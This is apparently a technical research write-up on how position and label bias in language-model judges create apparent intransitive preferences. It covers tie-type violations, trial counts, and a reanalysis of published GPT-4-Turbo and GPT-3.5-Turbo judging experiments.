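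The example matters for research that controls for order by holding it fixed. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven language models with the lower-numbered item of every pair first, and separately with it second. The violations of transitivity persisted, which they took as evidence against an explanation based on order. Testing each order separately prevents violations that come from mixing the two, but each test still uses a list order, which can produce violations by itself.

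Their measure was based on strong stochastic transitivity, which position bias breaks more easily than the weak condition. With values of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 and b = 1, the chances in the table would be 0.711, 0.711 and 0.690. No cycle appears, but strong stochastic transitivity requires the last figure to be at least as high as the other two. The violations they found may still be too large for position bias to explain, but the fact that they persist in a fixed order doesn't show this.

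Position bias in a fixed order can look like a mixture of several rankings, the explanation Chawla and colleagues propose. In the example with unlimited data, the probabilities of choosing 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1 add up to about 1.75. A random utility model allows any sum between 1 and 2, so a mixture of rankings would fit these probabilities exactly, even though the language model has only one ranking and a position bias.

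### Why labels can act like value or like position

A label that stays with one option in every question can't cause a cycle by itself. If A, B and C are again worth 5.25, 5.10 and 5.00, and there is no position bias but C always carries a label worth 0.2, then C counts as 5.20 in every comparison. It now beats B but still loses to A, so the ranking changes from A, B, C to A, C, B without producing a cycle. The label's effect cancels out in the sum around the triple, just as each option's value does.

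Xu and colleagues prove that comparisons alone can't distinguish a judge's liking for a fixed feature of an answer from the answer's real value. In their main example, wordy answers win more often, and every result fits equally well whether the judge likes wordiness or the wordy answers are better. In 48 sets of verdicts, the data fitted every split between the two explanations equally well, and using 26 times as many comparisons didn't change this. Comparisons can separate the effect of position from value because the same option can come first in one question and second in another.

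A label that always marks the same slot, such as "A" for the first option, has the same kind of effect as position. The label bonus and the position bonus add up to a single b, and all the cycle rates above apply to that total.

Researchers disagree about whether label bias or position bias is usually larger. *GYROval* (2026) describes one study in which label bias outweighs position bias and another in which a preference for "A" persists across 43 models even when the options are in random order. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found that position mattered more than the label when three models answered 400 legal multiple-choice questions with the right answer placed in each of the four slots in turn. As long as each label stays with its slot, only the sum of the two biases matters for predicting cycles.

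Random labels cause a different problem if they stay fixed for a pair. Chawla and colleagues' published procedure draws two letters for each pair and keeps them in both orders and in every wording of the question. If the model favours an option's letter against one rival, the option keeps that advantage every time the researcher asks about that pair, but it may lose it against the next rival. In the example with A, B and C, a letter bonus of 0.2 that went to B against A and to C against B would produce the original cycle without any position bias, and asking both orders wouldn't remove it. Drawing new letters for every question would let the effect average out.

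### How to simulate the model

The formulas cover three options and evenly spread values. For other cases, a short simulation gives the cycle rate to expect from position bias alone:

1. Give each option a value. Random values between 0 and 1 reproduce the table of rates, but scores estimated from the study's own data are better.
2. Choose a starting value for b. For the version with noise, Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment*, estimate it from the average probability of the first option over random pairs. An average of 70% gives log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. This is too low if the values are far apart, and a bias that changes direction can cancel out of the average.
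3. Decide which option of each pair comes first by the study's own presentation schedule.
4. Add b to the first option and pick the higher total. For noisy answers, turn the log-odds into a probability and draw the answer at random.
5. Count the cyclic triples. Then swap the order of every pair and count how many answers change.
6. Repeat this about 10,000 times with new values and average the results. With three options, b = 0.2 and no noise, the cycle rates should come out within a percentage point of 4.8%, 1.5% and 14.8% for the three schedules.
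7. Adjust b until the simulated flip rate matches the one in the study, and compare the cycle rates.

In the noisy version, some answers change between the two orders by chance, so the simulation should include each question as many times as the study did. The simulation is also worth rerunning with a bias that varies from pair to pair. In their simulations, Cai and colleagues added a random amount to each pair's bias, with a standard deviation of up to 1.

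## Asking both orders and repeating the question: which cycles remain

If a language model gives the same bonus to whichever option comes first, asking about each pair in both orders prevents strict cycles but leaves many ties. In the earlier example, A, B and C are worth 5.25, 5.10 and 5.00, and the first option gains 0.20. A beats B when A comes first and loses when B comes first, so the pooled result is a tie. B and C tie for the same reason. A beats C in both orders because the gap between them is larger than the bonus. The strict cycle is gone, but the two ties and A's win over C form a tie-type violation.

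When the answers contain no randomness, every pair with a gap below the bonus b becomes a tie, and in every other pair the better option wins in both orders. The worse option never wins in both orders, so a strict cycle is impossible. A tie-type violation appears when both neighbouring gaps are below b and the outer gap is above it. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of this is N − R (as defined earlier), which simplifies to 3b² − 4b³ when b is at most one half.

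| Bonus b | Strict cycles, one random order per pair | Strict cycles, both orders | Tie-type violations, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.35% | 0% | 2.6% |
| 0.2 | 4.8% | 0% | 8.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.45% | 0% | 16.2% |
| 0.5 | 18.75% | 0% | 25% |
| 1 | 25% | 0% | 0% |

For bonuses up to about 0.6, tie-type violations are more common than the strict cycles they replace. If a researcher counts both as intransitive, asking both orders would therefore make the model look less consistent. With a bonus of 0.2, the rate of intransitivity would rise from 4.8% to 8.8%, even though the model's values and bias are the same.

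Some published measures count tie-type violations. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) scores a judge by the smallest number of verdicts that must change to turn its preferences into a ranking with ties. In such a ranking, two options that tie with a third must also tie with each other, so each tie-type violation requires a change. A judge with perfectly stable values and a modest position bias would therefore look incoherent by this measure. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue instead that a judge can validly tie A with B and B with C but not A with C, because the gap between A and C may be large enough for the judge to detect while the two smaller gaps are not.

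### Ties that don't carry over

Economists had a theory of this pattern long before language models. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped the usual assumption that indifference is transitive because people can't perceive very small differences in value, as in the sugar example.

Luce called such a preference relation a semiorder. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, restates Scott and Suppes's theorem that a relation on a finite set is a semiorder if and only if every option can be given a number such that A is preferred to B exactly when A's number exceeds B's by more than a fixed threshold. The pooled answers in the bonus model have this form, with b as the threshold.

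The threshold in the sugar example exists because the person can't taste a difference of one gram. A language model may well distinguish two options that tie, but the bonus outweighs the difference, so a tie in the pooled answers means only that the gap is smaller than b.

Semiorders also obey two conditions on sets of four options, which a researcher can check when the answers contain no randomness. "Beats" here means winning in both orders:

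- If A beats B and C beats D, then A beats D or C beats B.
- If A beats B and B beats C, then any fourth option D either loses to A or beats C.

The first condition holds because the gaps from A to B and from C to D add up to more than 2b. The gaps from A to D and from C to B have the same sum, so at least one of them exceeds b. The second holds because the gap from A to C exceeds 2b, so the gap from A to D or the gap from D to C must exceed b. Answers that break either condition can't come from a constant bonus, even if no triple contains a strict cycle.

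### What to do with a tie

Recording a tie when the two orders disagree is common. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) attributes the rule to a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) uses a version of it to find the best of several responses. The judge compares every pair of responses in both orders. A response that wins both times gets one point, and if the two orders disagree, each response gets half a point.

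Half points handle a tie-type violation well. In the example, A gets 1.5 points, B gets 1 and C gets 0.5, which is the correct ranking. With a constant bonus and no randomness, this method never puts a worse option above a better one, because the better option does at least as well against every rival. It can still leave two options tied if they get the same results against every rival.

Forcing a winner in each tied pair brings the cycles back. Breaking ties with a coin flip has the same effect as randomly choosing which option comes first, so the rate of strict cycles returns to N/4, the random-order rate.

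If the option that comes earlier in a random list wins every tie, the rate is instead (N − R)/6, the list-order rate. With a bonus of 0.2, the two rules produce strict cycles in 4.8% and 1.5% of triples. In both cases, the number of cycles is the same as before, even though the researcher has asked twice as many questions.

Forced choices also hide how many ties there were, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no amount of forced-choice data can reveal the number. Suppose a judge that must choose between A and B picks A 60% of the time. It may prefer A in 60% of cases and B in 40%, or it may prefer A in 20% of cases, consider the other 80% ties, and split those evenly between A and B. The data would be the same either way.

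Recording a tie when the two orders disagree can make a model's verdicts less accurate if one answer is clearly right. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), this rule raised Gemini Flash's agreement with human verdicts by 4.7 percentage points on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers. But on the adversarial pairs in the LLMBar benchmark, where the worse answer is superficially attractive, it lowered every model's agreement by 3 to 13 points because it turned correct verdicts into ties. A prompt that combined step-by-step reasoning with a scoring guide produced fewer ties because the two orders disagreed less often.

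### Why pooled majorities can't cycle when answers are noisy

In the version of the model with noise, asking both orders goes further and recovers the ranking itself, given enough trials. Write g for the value of i minus the value of j, in log-odds, and σ(x) for the probability that corresponds to log-odds of x. The model chooses i with probability σ(g + b) when i comes first and σ(g − b) when i comes second. The pooled share is the average of the two:

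P(i over j) = ½[σ(g + b) + σ(g − b)]

Both terms rise with g, so the average does too. When g is zero, the terms are σ(b) and σ(−b), which add up to 1, so the average is one half. Therefore, i wins a true majority if and only if it has the higher value. Values are numbers and can't form a cycle, so the majorities can't either. Cai and colleagues give the same proof for language models that act as judges.

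The pooled shares also satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, because a larger gap between two options gives a larger share, and the gap between the best and worst options is at least as large as the gap between either of them and the middle option. A constant bonus can break this condition when a researcher always uses the same order, but not when both orders count equally.

The bonus still distorts the size of the shares, which can mislead a researcher who tests whether the log-odds around a triple sum to zero. Suppose the neighbouring gaps are both 1, the outer gap is 2, and the bonus b is 4. The pooled shares are then 52.0%, 52.0% and 55.8%. Converted back to log-odds, the first two add up to 0.16 but the third is 0.23, so the sum around the triple isn't zero. Cai and colleagues prove that this happens for almost any set of values. Averaging the log-odds from the two orders, instead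 of the probabilities, removes the distortion and gives exactly 1, 1 and 2.

### How many trials it takes

A strong bias makes each answer less informative, so the researcher needs more of them. If b is 4 and the gap is 0.2, the better option's pooled share is only 50.4%, compared with 55% for an unbiased model.

For small gaps, order bias multiplies the number of trials needed by c = 1/[4p(1 − p)], where p is the probability that the first of two equally good options wins. A small gap g changes the probability in each order by about p(1 − p)g, compared with g/4 in an unbiased model, so the bias divides the effect by c. It also divides the variance of the answers within each order by c, because the model nearly always picks the same position. The number of trials needed is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the effect, so it rises by a factor of c²/c = c.

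This assumes that the researcher asks each pair equally often in both orders. If a coin flip sets the order of each trial and the researcher only tallies the wins, chance differences in how often each option comes first add noise. The variance is then as large as for an unbiased model, and the researcher needs c² times as many trials as that model would require.

| Bonus b (log-odds) | First of two equal options wins | Trials needed, both orders equally often | Trials needed, random order each time |
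|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 2 | 88% | 2.4 times | 5.7 times |
| 3 | 95% | 5.5 times | 31 times |
| 4 | 98% | 14 times | 200 times |

With a gap of 0.2, an unbiased model needs about 270 trials for the better option to win the majority 95% of the time. With a bonus of 4, this rises to about 3,800 trials if the orders are balanced and about 54,000 if they are random. A researcher who recorded the order of each trial can avoid most of the extra trials that random orders require by calculating the share for each order and averaging the two.

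Most judges need far fewer extra trials than this. DeepSeek-chat had the strongest position term of the fifteen judges that Xu and colleagues measured, at 2.40, and would need 3.3 times as many trials in balanced orders as an unbiased judge. But the bias that Zhang and colleagues fitted to Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on summaries amounts to about 4.7 in log-odds. If every question forced a choice, Haiku would need about 28 times as many trials as an unbiased judge in balanced orders and about 780 times as many in random ones.

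Reading the model's answer probabilities removes the need to repeat the question, since one reading in each order is enough. Liusie and colleagues note that two calls per comparison may still not be the best use of a limited number of calls. They suggest estimating a single bias term for all pairs and asking about each pair in one order only. This takes fewer calls, but it corrects every pair by the same amount, so it would leave errors wherever the order bias varies between pairs.

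### Three equally good options

Repetition can't settle a pair whose options have exactly equal value. Suppose three options have the same value and a researcher asks about each pair 20 times, ten in each order. If the model is unbiased, its answers split 10–10 for about 18% of pairs. Chance gives one option a majority in the rest, and about 14% of triples form strict cycles. If b is 4, the answers nearly always follow position, so 72% of pairs split 10–10 and only 0.6% of triples form strict cycles.

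The table shows how often equally good options produce each pattern, including when the researcher asks only once in each order:

| Bonus b | Trials per pair | Pairs that tie | Strict cycle | Two wins and an outer tie | Tie-type violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 50% | 3.1% | 18.8% | 37.5% |
| 4 | 2 | 96% | 0.001% | 0.2% | 9.9% |
| 0 | 20 | 18% | 14% | 18% | 7.7% |
| 4 | 20 | 72% | 0.6% | 8.5% | 44% |

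The fifth column covers triples in which A beats B and B beats C, but A ties with C. The first row gives the coin-flip baseline for studies that ask each question once in each order and record a tie when the two answers disagree. The familiar 25% baseline doesn't apply to these studies. If one of them found strict cycles in 3% of triples, that would be about as many as coin flips produce.

A low rate of strict cycles also doesn't show that the model is consistent here, because the rate depends on how many pairs tie. Among equally good options, exact ties become rarer with more trials, so the strict-cycle rate rises towards 25%. With a bonus of 4, it would reach about 14% after roughly 280 trials per pair. If the order is random on each trial, each answer is a fair coin flip regardless of the bias, so any odd number of trials gives the 25% baseline.

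It is better to count a win only when the split is too uneven to be chance. How uneven it must be depends on the order bias. If two options are equally good and the model is unbiased, a given option wins at least 12 of 20 trials about 25% of the time. With a bonus of 4 and balanced orders, this happens only about 1% of the time. A test that treats all 20 answers as flips of one fair coin would put the chance at about 25% in both cases.

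### When the bonus differs between pairs

So far the bonus has been the same for every pair, but real biases vary. Let b_ij be the bonus that i gets when it comes first against j, and b_ji the bonus that j gets when it comes first against i. Write u_i and u_j for their values. With both orders counting equally, i wins the majority when

σ(u_i − u_j + b_ij) + σ(u_i − u_j − b_ji) > 1

Since σ(x) and σ(−x) add up to 1, this is the same as

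2(u_i − u_j) + b_ij − b_ji > 0

If the bonus is the same in both orders, it cancels when the orders are pooled, and the majority follows the values, however large the bonus is and however much it varies between pairs. This also applies to the change of direction that Yin and colleagues found between good and poor options, provided the bonus depends only on how good the pair is overall.

The bonuses may also be unequal because some options gain more than others from coming first. Suppose A is worth 1.0 and gains 0.8 when it comes first, while B is worth 1.1 and gains only 0.4. The expression for A over B is 2 × (−0.1) + 0.4, or 0.2, so A wins the majority although B is worth more. But if each option's bonus is the same against every rival, half of it acts like extra value, so A counts as 1.4 and B as 1.3 in every comparison. Such bonuses can change the ranking, but they can't create a cycle.

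Only an asymmetry specific to the pair can leave a cycle. Suppose three options have equal values, and A gains 2 when it comes first against B, while B gains only 1 when it comes first against A. If B has the same advantage over C, and C over A, then each option beats the next about 57% of the time, averaged over both orders, and the cycle remains however many times the question is repeated.

A study's design can cause such an asymmetry, as the fixed letters in Chawla and colleagues' procedure can. If an asymmetry remains after the labels and the rest of the prompt are properly varied, the distinction between bias and preference becomes less clear. The model then favours A over B in both orders, for some reason specific to that pair. A cyclic preference would produce the same pattern, so choices alone aren't enough to distinguish bias from preference.

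Bonuses that are equal within each pair but differ between pairs can break strong stochastic transitivity without producing a cycle. Suppose the gaps are 1 from A to B, 1 from B to C and 2 from A to C. The bonus is 4 when A meets C and zero otherwise:

| Pair | Gap | Bonus | Better option's pooled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 0.731 |
| B and C | 1 | 0 | 0.731 |
| A and C | 2 | 4 | 0.558 |

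The strong condition requires the last share to be at least 0.731. The actual share is far lower, but the majorities still rank the options A, B, C. A study that measures violations of the strong condition could therefore find many in fully counterbalanced data, even if the model has a single, stable ranking.

### Signs that a cycle is real

Reversing every order is the simplest way to check a cycle from a study that used one order per pair. If a constant bonus for the first option caused the cycle, the same cycle can't appear again. If the true ranking is A, B, C and all three gaps are smaller than the bonus, the first option always wins, so reversing the orders reverses every answer and the cycle runs the other way. If only the gap between A and C is larger than the bonus, A still beats C, but A now also beats B and B beats C, which gives the correct ranking.

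A strong cyclic preference would give the same cycle in both orders, but noisy answers can also repeat a cycle by chance. If each answer were a coin flip, a given cycle would come back one time in eight, so the researcher should repeat the questions or read the model's answer probabilities. With probabilities, the researcher can add up the log-odds around the triple before and after the reversal, then average the two sums. The part due to a constant bonus changes sign while the part due to a cyclic preference stays the same, so the average isolates the cyclic preference.

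A cycle is also suspicious if all its pairs survive swapping, meaning that the same option wins in both orders. If position adds a constant bonus and there is no noise, a pair survives only when the gap between its options is larger than the bonus, so the better option wins. Three such results always form a ranking. Maas and colleagues proposed a stability filter for human judges, which fails under position bias if the order stays the same. Swapping the order fixes this. Pairs can still survive by luck. Among equally good options, a quarter of the triples in which all three pairs survive form cycles, whatever the size of the bonus. Hardly any triples survive a strong bias, so it would be hard to explain a large number of surviving triples with many cycles among them by position alone.

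Two strict wins with an outer tie should not occur either. If A beats B and B beats C in both orders, each gap exceeds b, so the gap from A to C exceeds 2b and A should beat C in both orders too. But noise easily produces this pattern when the options are close and the trials few, and the coin-flip baseline produces it 18.8% of the time. A larger bonus for one pair can also produce it. The model in the last table would record it even without noise, because the bonus of 4 exceeds the gap of 2. The pattern is therefore evidence against a constant bonus, but not necessarily of cyclic values.

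Published counts don't always separate strict cycles from outer ties, in which A beats B and B beats C, but A ties with C. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts both as circular inconsistencies, because its definition requires only that A fail to beat C. Brocai and Becker report strict cycles, outer ties and tie-type violations separately, which makes their results much easier to compare with the bonus model.

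The direction of the cycles is a less reliable sign of a real cyclic preference. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) describes an argument some economists have used in experiments on people. If the only people who give cyclic answers are indifferent and choose at random, cycles in both directions should be equally common, so an excess in one direction would show a real cyclic preference. The paper objects that people who aren't indifferent may also make errors, and that transitive preferences with errors need not produce equal numbers of cycles in each direction.

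Position bias can also make the economists' test detect a preference for one cycle over the other in a model whose values form an ordinary ranking. When only the gap between A and C is larger than the bonus, the only possible cycle is the one in which B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C. With evenly spread values, a bonus of 0.2 and random orders, about 73% of cycles run in this direction.

If a strict cycle remains when each pair is asked equally often in both orders, and its majorities are too large to be chance, it can't be explained by a position bonus that is equal for both options in each pair. It may still come from a mixture of transitive rankings, unless the three probabilities around the cycle (A over B, B over C, and C over A) add up to more than 2.

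## GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judging chatbot answers

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) reports enough detail about two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, to test these predictions on real chatbot answers. Both models are now several generations old, so the results show how position bias and ties interact rather than how current models behave.

The answers came from AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions on which a judge compares each chatbot's answers with those of one fixed baseline chatbot. Ranking chatbots this way assumes that the judge's preferences are transitive. If they form cycles, the ranking depends on which chatbot is the baseline.

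The experiment used four triples of chatbots. In one, the chatbots' AlpacaEval win rates were far apart (51.3%, 26.5% and 14.7%). In another, they were close together (26.5%, 25.6% and 22.1%). In the remaining two, only one neighbouring pair was close. For every instruction, each judge compared the three answers in pairs, in both orders, with two calls per order at temperature 0. An answer's score in each pair was the average probability the judge gave it over the four calls, and a score between 0.475 and 0.525 counted as a tie.

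The published prompt labels the first answer "m" and the second "M". Position bias and label bias therefore add up to a single bonus, and swapping the answers reverses both.

### One set of answers, two violation rates

The share of instructions with a violation of transitivity depends heavily on whether near-even averages count as ties:

| Chatbots compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no ties |
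|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (far apart) | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, early GPT-4 (close) | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

The judges' answers are the same in both columns. Suppose a judge's averages are 0.52 for A over B, 0.52 for B over C and 0.54 for A over C. Without a tie band, these form the ranking A, B, C. With the band, A ties with B, B ties with C and A beats C, which is a tie-type violation.

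Any strict cycle that exists with the band also exists without it, so strict cycles occur on at most 2% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's instructions. Therefore, at least 90% of its violations in each triple include a tie.

This is why the 21% to 23% can't be compared with the 25% baseline, which applies to strict cycles when ties are impossible. Only the figures without ties can be compared with it, and they are very small. When ties are possible, three pairs have 27 patterns of wins, ties and losses, and 14 of them violate transitivity. A judge that flips a coin for each of the two answer orders, with disagreements recorded as ties, violates it 59% of the time. If 92% of pairs tied and coin flips decided the rest, the rate would be about 21%. Very different judges can therefore produce a rate in the low twenties.

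Xu and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge, is less transitive, but this conclusion depends on the band used for ties. Across the four triples, the percentages without ties correspond to 43 violations for GPT-4-Turbo and 42 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, out of 3,220 each.

The band also affects the two judges differently, because a strong position bonus moves averages closer to one half. The next table, calculated with the pooled-share formula for noisy answers, shows the value gap at which the better answer's average reaches 0.525 and how often an unbiased judge would choose the better answer at that gap.

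| Position bonus (log-odds) | Value gap needed to escape the band | Unbiased judge picks the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 52.5% |
| 2 | 0.24 | 56% |
| 3 | 0.53 | 63% |
| 4 | 1.17 | 76% |
| 5 | 2.07 | 89% |

So a band that looks narrow can cover fairly clear differences if the judge is biased enough. Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities would avoid this, because the band would then cover the same range of differences for every judge.

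### Why GPT-3.5's averages piled up at one half

The order of the answers decided most of GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts. Swapping the two answers reversed its preference in 73% to 83% of comparisons, depending on the pair of chatbots, and changed at least one of the three preferences on about 96% of instructions. Its probabilities clustered near 0 and 1 when the answers were shown in a single order, but averaging the two orders produced a sharp peak at 0.5.

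Surprisingly, these small remaining differences still formed rankings. If GPT-3.5-Turbo had no preference and the differences were random, about 25% of instructions would show a strict cycle when no ties are counted, but at most 2% did. In Yin and colleagues' terms, its preferences look fragile rather than absent.

Xu and colleagues guess that other biases produce the ranking, such as a bias toward longer answers or certain tokens. The bonus model supports the length explanation, because an answer has the same length in every comparison. A bias toward the token "m" can't produce a ranking, because "m" always marks the first answer, so swapping the answers cancels its effect.

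But a weak preference for real quality could explain the low cycle rate without a second bias, since it would also leave a ranking after swapping. Xu, Zeng and colleagues proved that comparisons alone can't distinguish such a preference from a preference for length.

GPT-3.5-Turbo also does worse on the study's "soft" measure of intransitivity, scoring about 0.26 against 0.11 to 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo. This measures the mismatch between the third pair's observed win probability and the one predicted from the other two pairs, assuming that log-odds are differences in value. Position bias inflates the mismatch even for a judge with one stable ranking, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's high score is only weak evidence that its values are cyclic.

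### Swapping compared with random order

Xu and colleagues also tried judging each pair in one randomly chosen order, which takes half as many judgments as averaging both orders. Averaging produced 17% to 44% fewer violations than the random order for GPT-4-Turbo. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, it slightly increased them, from about 20% of instructions to about 22%.

Without noise, the bonus model predicts an increase for both judges, which is the right direction for GPT-3.5-Turbo but the wrong one for GPT-4-Turbo. The table below shows the violations expected from the average flip rate for each triple if values were evenly spread and answers had no noise. The calculation for both orders treats every flip as a tie.

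| Judge and triple | Flip rate | Random order, calculated | Random order, observed | Both orders, calculated | Both orders, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, far apart | 28% | 2.9% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, lower two close | 34% | 4.4% | 8.1% | 8.1% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, upper two close | 32% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, all close | 40% | 5.9% | 10.2% | 10.7% | 8.4% |
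| GPT-3.5-Turbo, far apart | 78% | 20.0% | 20.6% | 24.7% | 21.4% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, lower two close | 76% | 19.2% | 19.5% | 24.9% | 22.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, upper two close | 78% | 19.8% | 19.5% | 24.7% | 22.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, all close | 78% | 19.7% | 19.6% | 24.8% | 20.9% |

For GPT-3.5-Turbo in random order, the calculated rates are within a percentage point of the observed ones. Its probabilities in a single order were mostly extreme, so few pairs tied and most of these violations must be strict cycles. The 25% baseline is therefore the right comparison here, and the judge's violation rate is close to it. Swapping worked as intended and removed nearly all of the strict cycles, but tie-type violations replaced them, so the total barely changed.

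GPT-4-Turbo's random-order rates are almost twice the calculated ones. Position could still account for all of the violations, because values that bunch together produce more cycles than evenly spread ones, and every observed rate is below the general upper limit of three eighths of the flip rate. Noise and the tie band may also have added some violations. When both orders were used, the observed rates were below the calculated ones, probably because some flips averaged out to a clear winner instead of a tie. That would explain why swapping reduced GPT-4-Turbo's violations instead of raising them.

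Xu and colleagues also analyzed all triples of 20 chatbots, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. For each triple and instruction, they added up how far the judge's probabilities moved when the order of the answers changed, which gives a number between 0 and 3. Violations rose from 0.05% in the lowest of six ranges of this sum to 40% in the highest. This fits an explanation based on position, but the relationship is partly arithmetic, because a preference that reverses almost completely averages out near one half and counts as a tie. The 40% is also well above the 25% that coin flips produce without ties.

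When the researchers compared the 20 chatbots by averaging GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all 805 instructions, they no longer found any strict cycles. With one random reading per comparison, they found one cycle, in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

Rankings still shifted with the choice of baseline, and only 20% of the chatbots kept the same rank under all 20 possible baselines. This can happen even if the judge's values aren't cyclic, because chatbots have different strengths and one may do unusually well against a particular rival. With a correction for answer length, comparing every chatbot with every other raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 95.0% to 96.4%.

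### What position cannot explain

We can look for violations that position can't explain among the instructions where all three preferences stayed the same after the answers were swapped. Without noise, a constant position bonus never produces a violation on these instructions. The closely matched triple is the best one to check, because cycles are most likely when the differences between answers are small.

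With the ordinary prompt, all three of GPT-4-Turbo's preferences survived on 217 instructions, and they were non-transitive on one of them. The researchers then varied the prompt. Some versions asked the judge to reason step by step before choosing, some gave it a checklist of yes-or-no criteria that GPT-4-Turbo had written for the instruction, and some allowed it to declare a tie.

| Prompt | Instructions where all three preferences survived | Violations among these | All violations, with tie band | All violations, without tie band |
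|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct choice | 217 | 1 | 68 | 23 |
| Checklist | 227 | 0 | 64 | 23 |
| Reasoning | 301 | 1 | 153 | 47 |
| Reasoning and checklist | 268 | 5 | 177 | 52 |
| Reasoning, ties allowed | 210 | 5 | 144 | 92 |
| Reasoning, checklist, ties allowed | 181 | 10 | 193 | 139 |

Xu and colleagues take the remaining violations as a sign that the judge's own criteria can produce cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, when answers are similar in quality. For example, a judge might prefer whichever answer is better on two of three criteria. Suppose it ranks the answers A > B > C for accuracy, C > A > B for completeness and B > C > A for clarity. A then beats B on accuracy and completeness, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on completeness and clarity. Swapping the order of the answers would not remove this cycle, because position bias did not cause it.

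One case in 217 is very weak evidence for this, because it can happen by chance. If a judge chooses at random in each order, all three of its preferences will be the same in both orders about one time in eight, and a quarter of those consistent sets will form a cycle. Random choices on about 32 of the 805 instructions would therefore produce one consistent cycle on average.

Ten cases in 181 are harder to attribute to luck. By the same reasoning, they would require random choice on roughly 320 instructions, which is a lot even for three closely matched chatbots. But this was the most extreme result among six prompts, and the researchers don't report rerunning the ten cases to see whether the cycles recurred. It was also the version that allowed ties. The study's definition would exclude ties, because a surviving preference must stay on the same side of one half. If a tie in both orders counted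 as surviving anyway, some of the ten could be tie-type violations. The prompt with reasoning and a checklist but no tie option avoids that doubt, but its five cases in 268 could also be luck.

If shifting criteria cause the cycles, holding the criteria constant should reduce them. The checklist alone cut GPT-4-Turbo's violations only from 68 to 64. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) tested a stronger version on 100 prompts, each with several answers from the small model Qwen2.5-7B. One judge read the whole checklist and gave a single verdict, while the other judged each item separately. Cycles were less common with separate judgments, which fits the idea that a judge weighs criteria differently from pair to pair, but many remained.

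That experiment measured the share of prompts with at least one cycle, which tends to rise with the number of answers. This share can be much higher than the average violation rate. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar report that when models judged summaries of news articles, average violation rates were only 0.8% to 4.1%, yet 33% to 67% of the articles had at least one three-way cycle.

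### Reasoning prompts and intransitivity

Step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4-Turbo less sensitive to order, raising the share of comparisons with the same verdict after the answers were swapped from 60% to 71%. But transitivity violations in the closely matched triple also rose, from 68 to 153. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning brings out the judge's inconsistent criteria.

Another possible explanation is that reasoning makes each verdict all-or-nothing. Suppose a judge that answers directly gives A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when it comes second. The average is 0.6, so A wins. If the judge reasons first, it may give A a probability of 1 in the first order and 0 in the second. The average is then 0.5, and the pair counts as a tie. Reasoning also adds noise if its wording varies between calls, which could explain why violations doubled even without the tie band.

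*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) provides evidence for the all-or-nothing effect. When GPT-4o chose between two answers from MT-Bench, the standard deviation of its verdicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.114 without reasoning and 0.012 with it. With reasoning, swapping the answers' order shifted the verdict by 0.108 on average, and the average squared shift was 0.100. These figures are so close that nearly every shift must have been either 0 or 1. Without reasoning, they were 0.132 and 0.056, so many of the shifts were partial.

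They also measured violations in two ways. The first took the judge's verdict in each order and recorded a tie when the verdicts disagreed. The second averaged the judge's probabilities across both orders before choosing a winner.

| Judge | Reasoning | Verdicts combined | Probabilities averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o | No | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 23.4% | 4.0% |
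| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 21.8% | 2.3% |

Averaging the probabilities reduced violations far more than dropping the reasoning did. For Llama 3.1 8B, averaging removed more than four fifths of the violations, much as removing the tie band did for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Reasoning raised the violation rate in every comparison, but by less than two percentage points. Xu and colleagues found that it doubled the rate, possibly because they tested prompts only on closely matched chatbots, where ties are most common.

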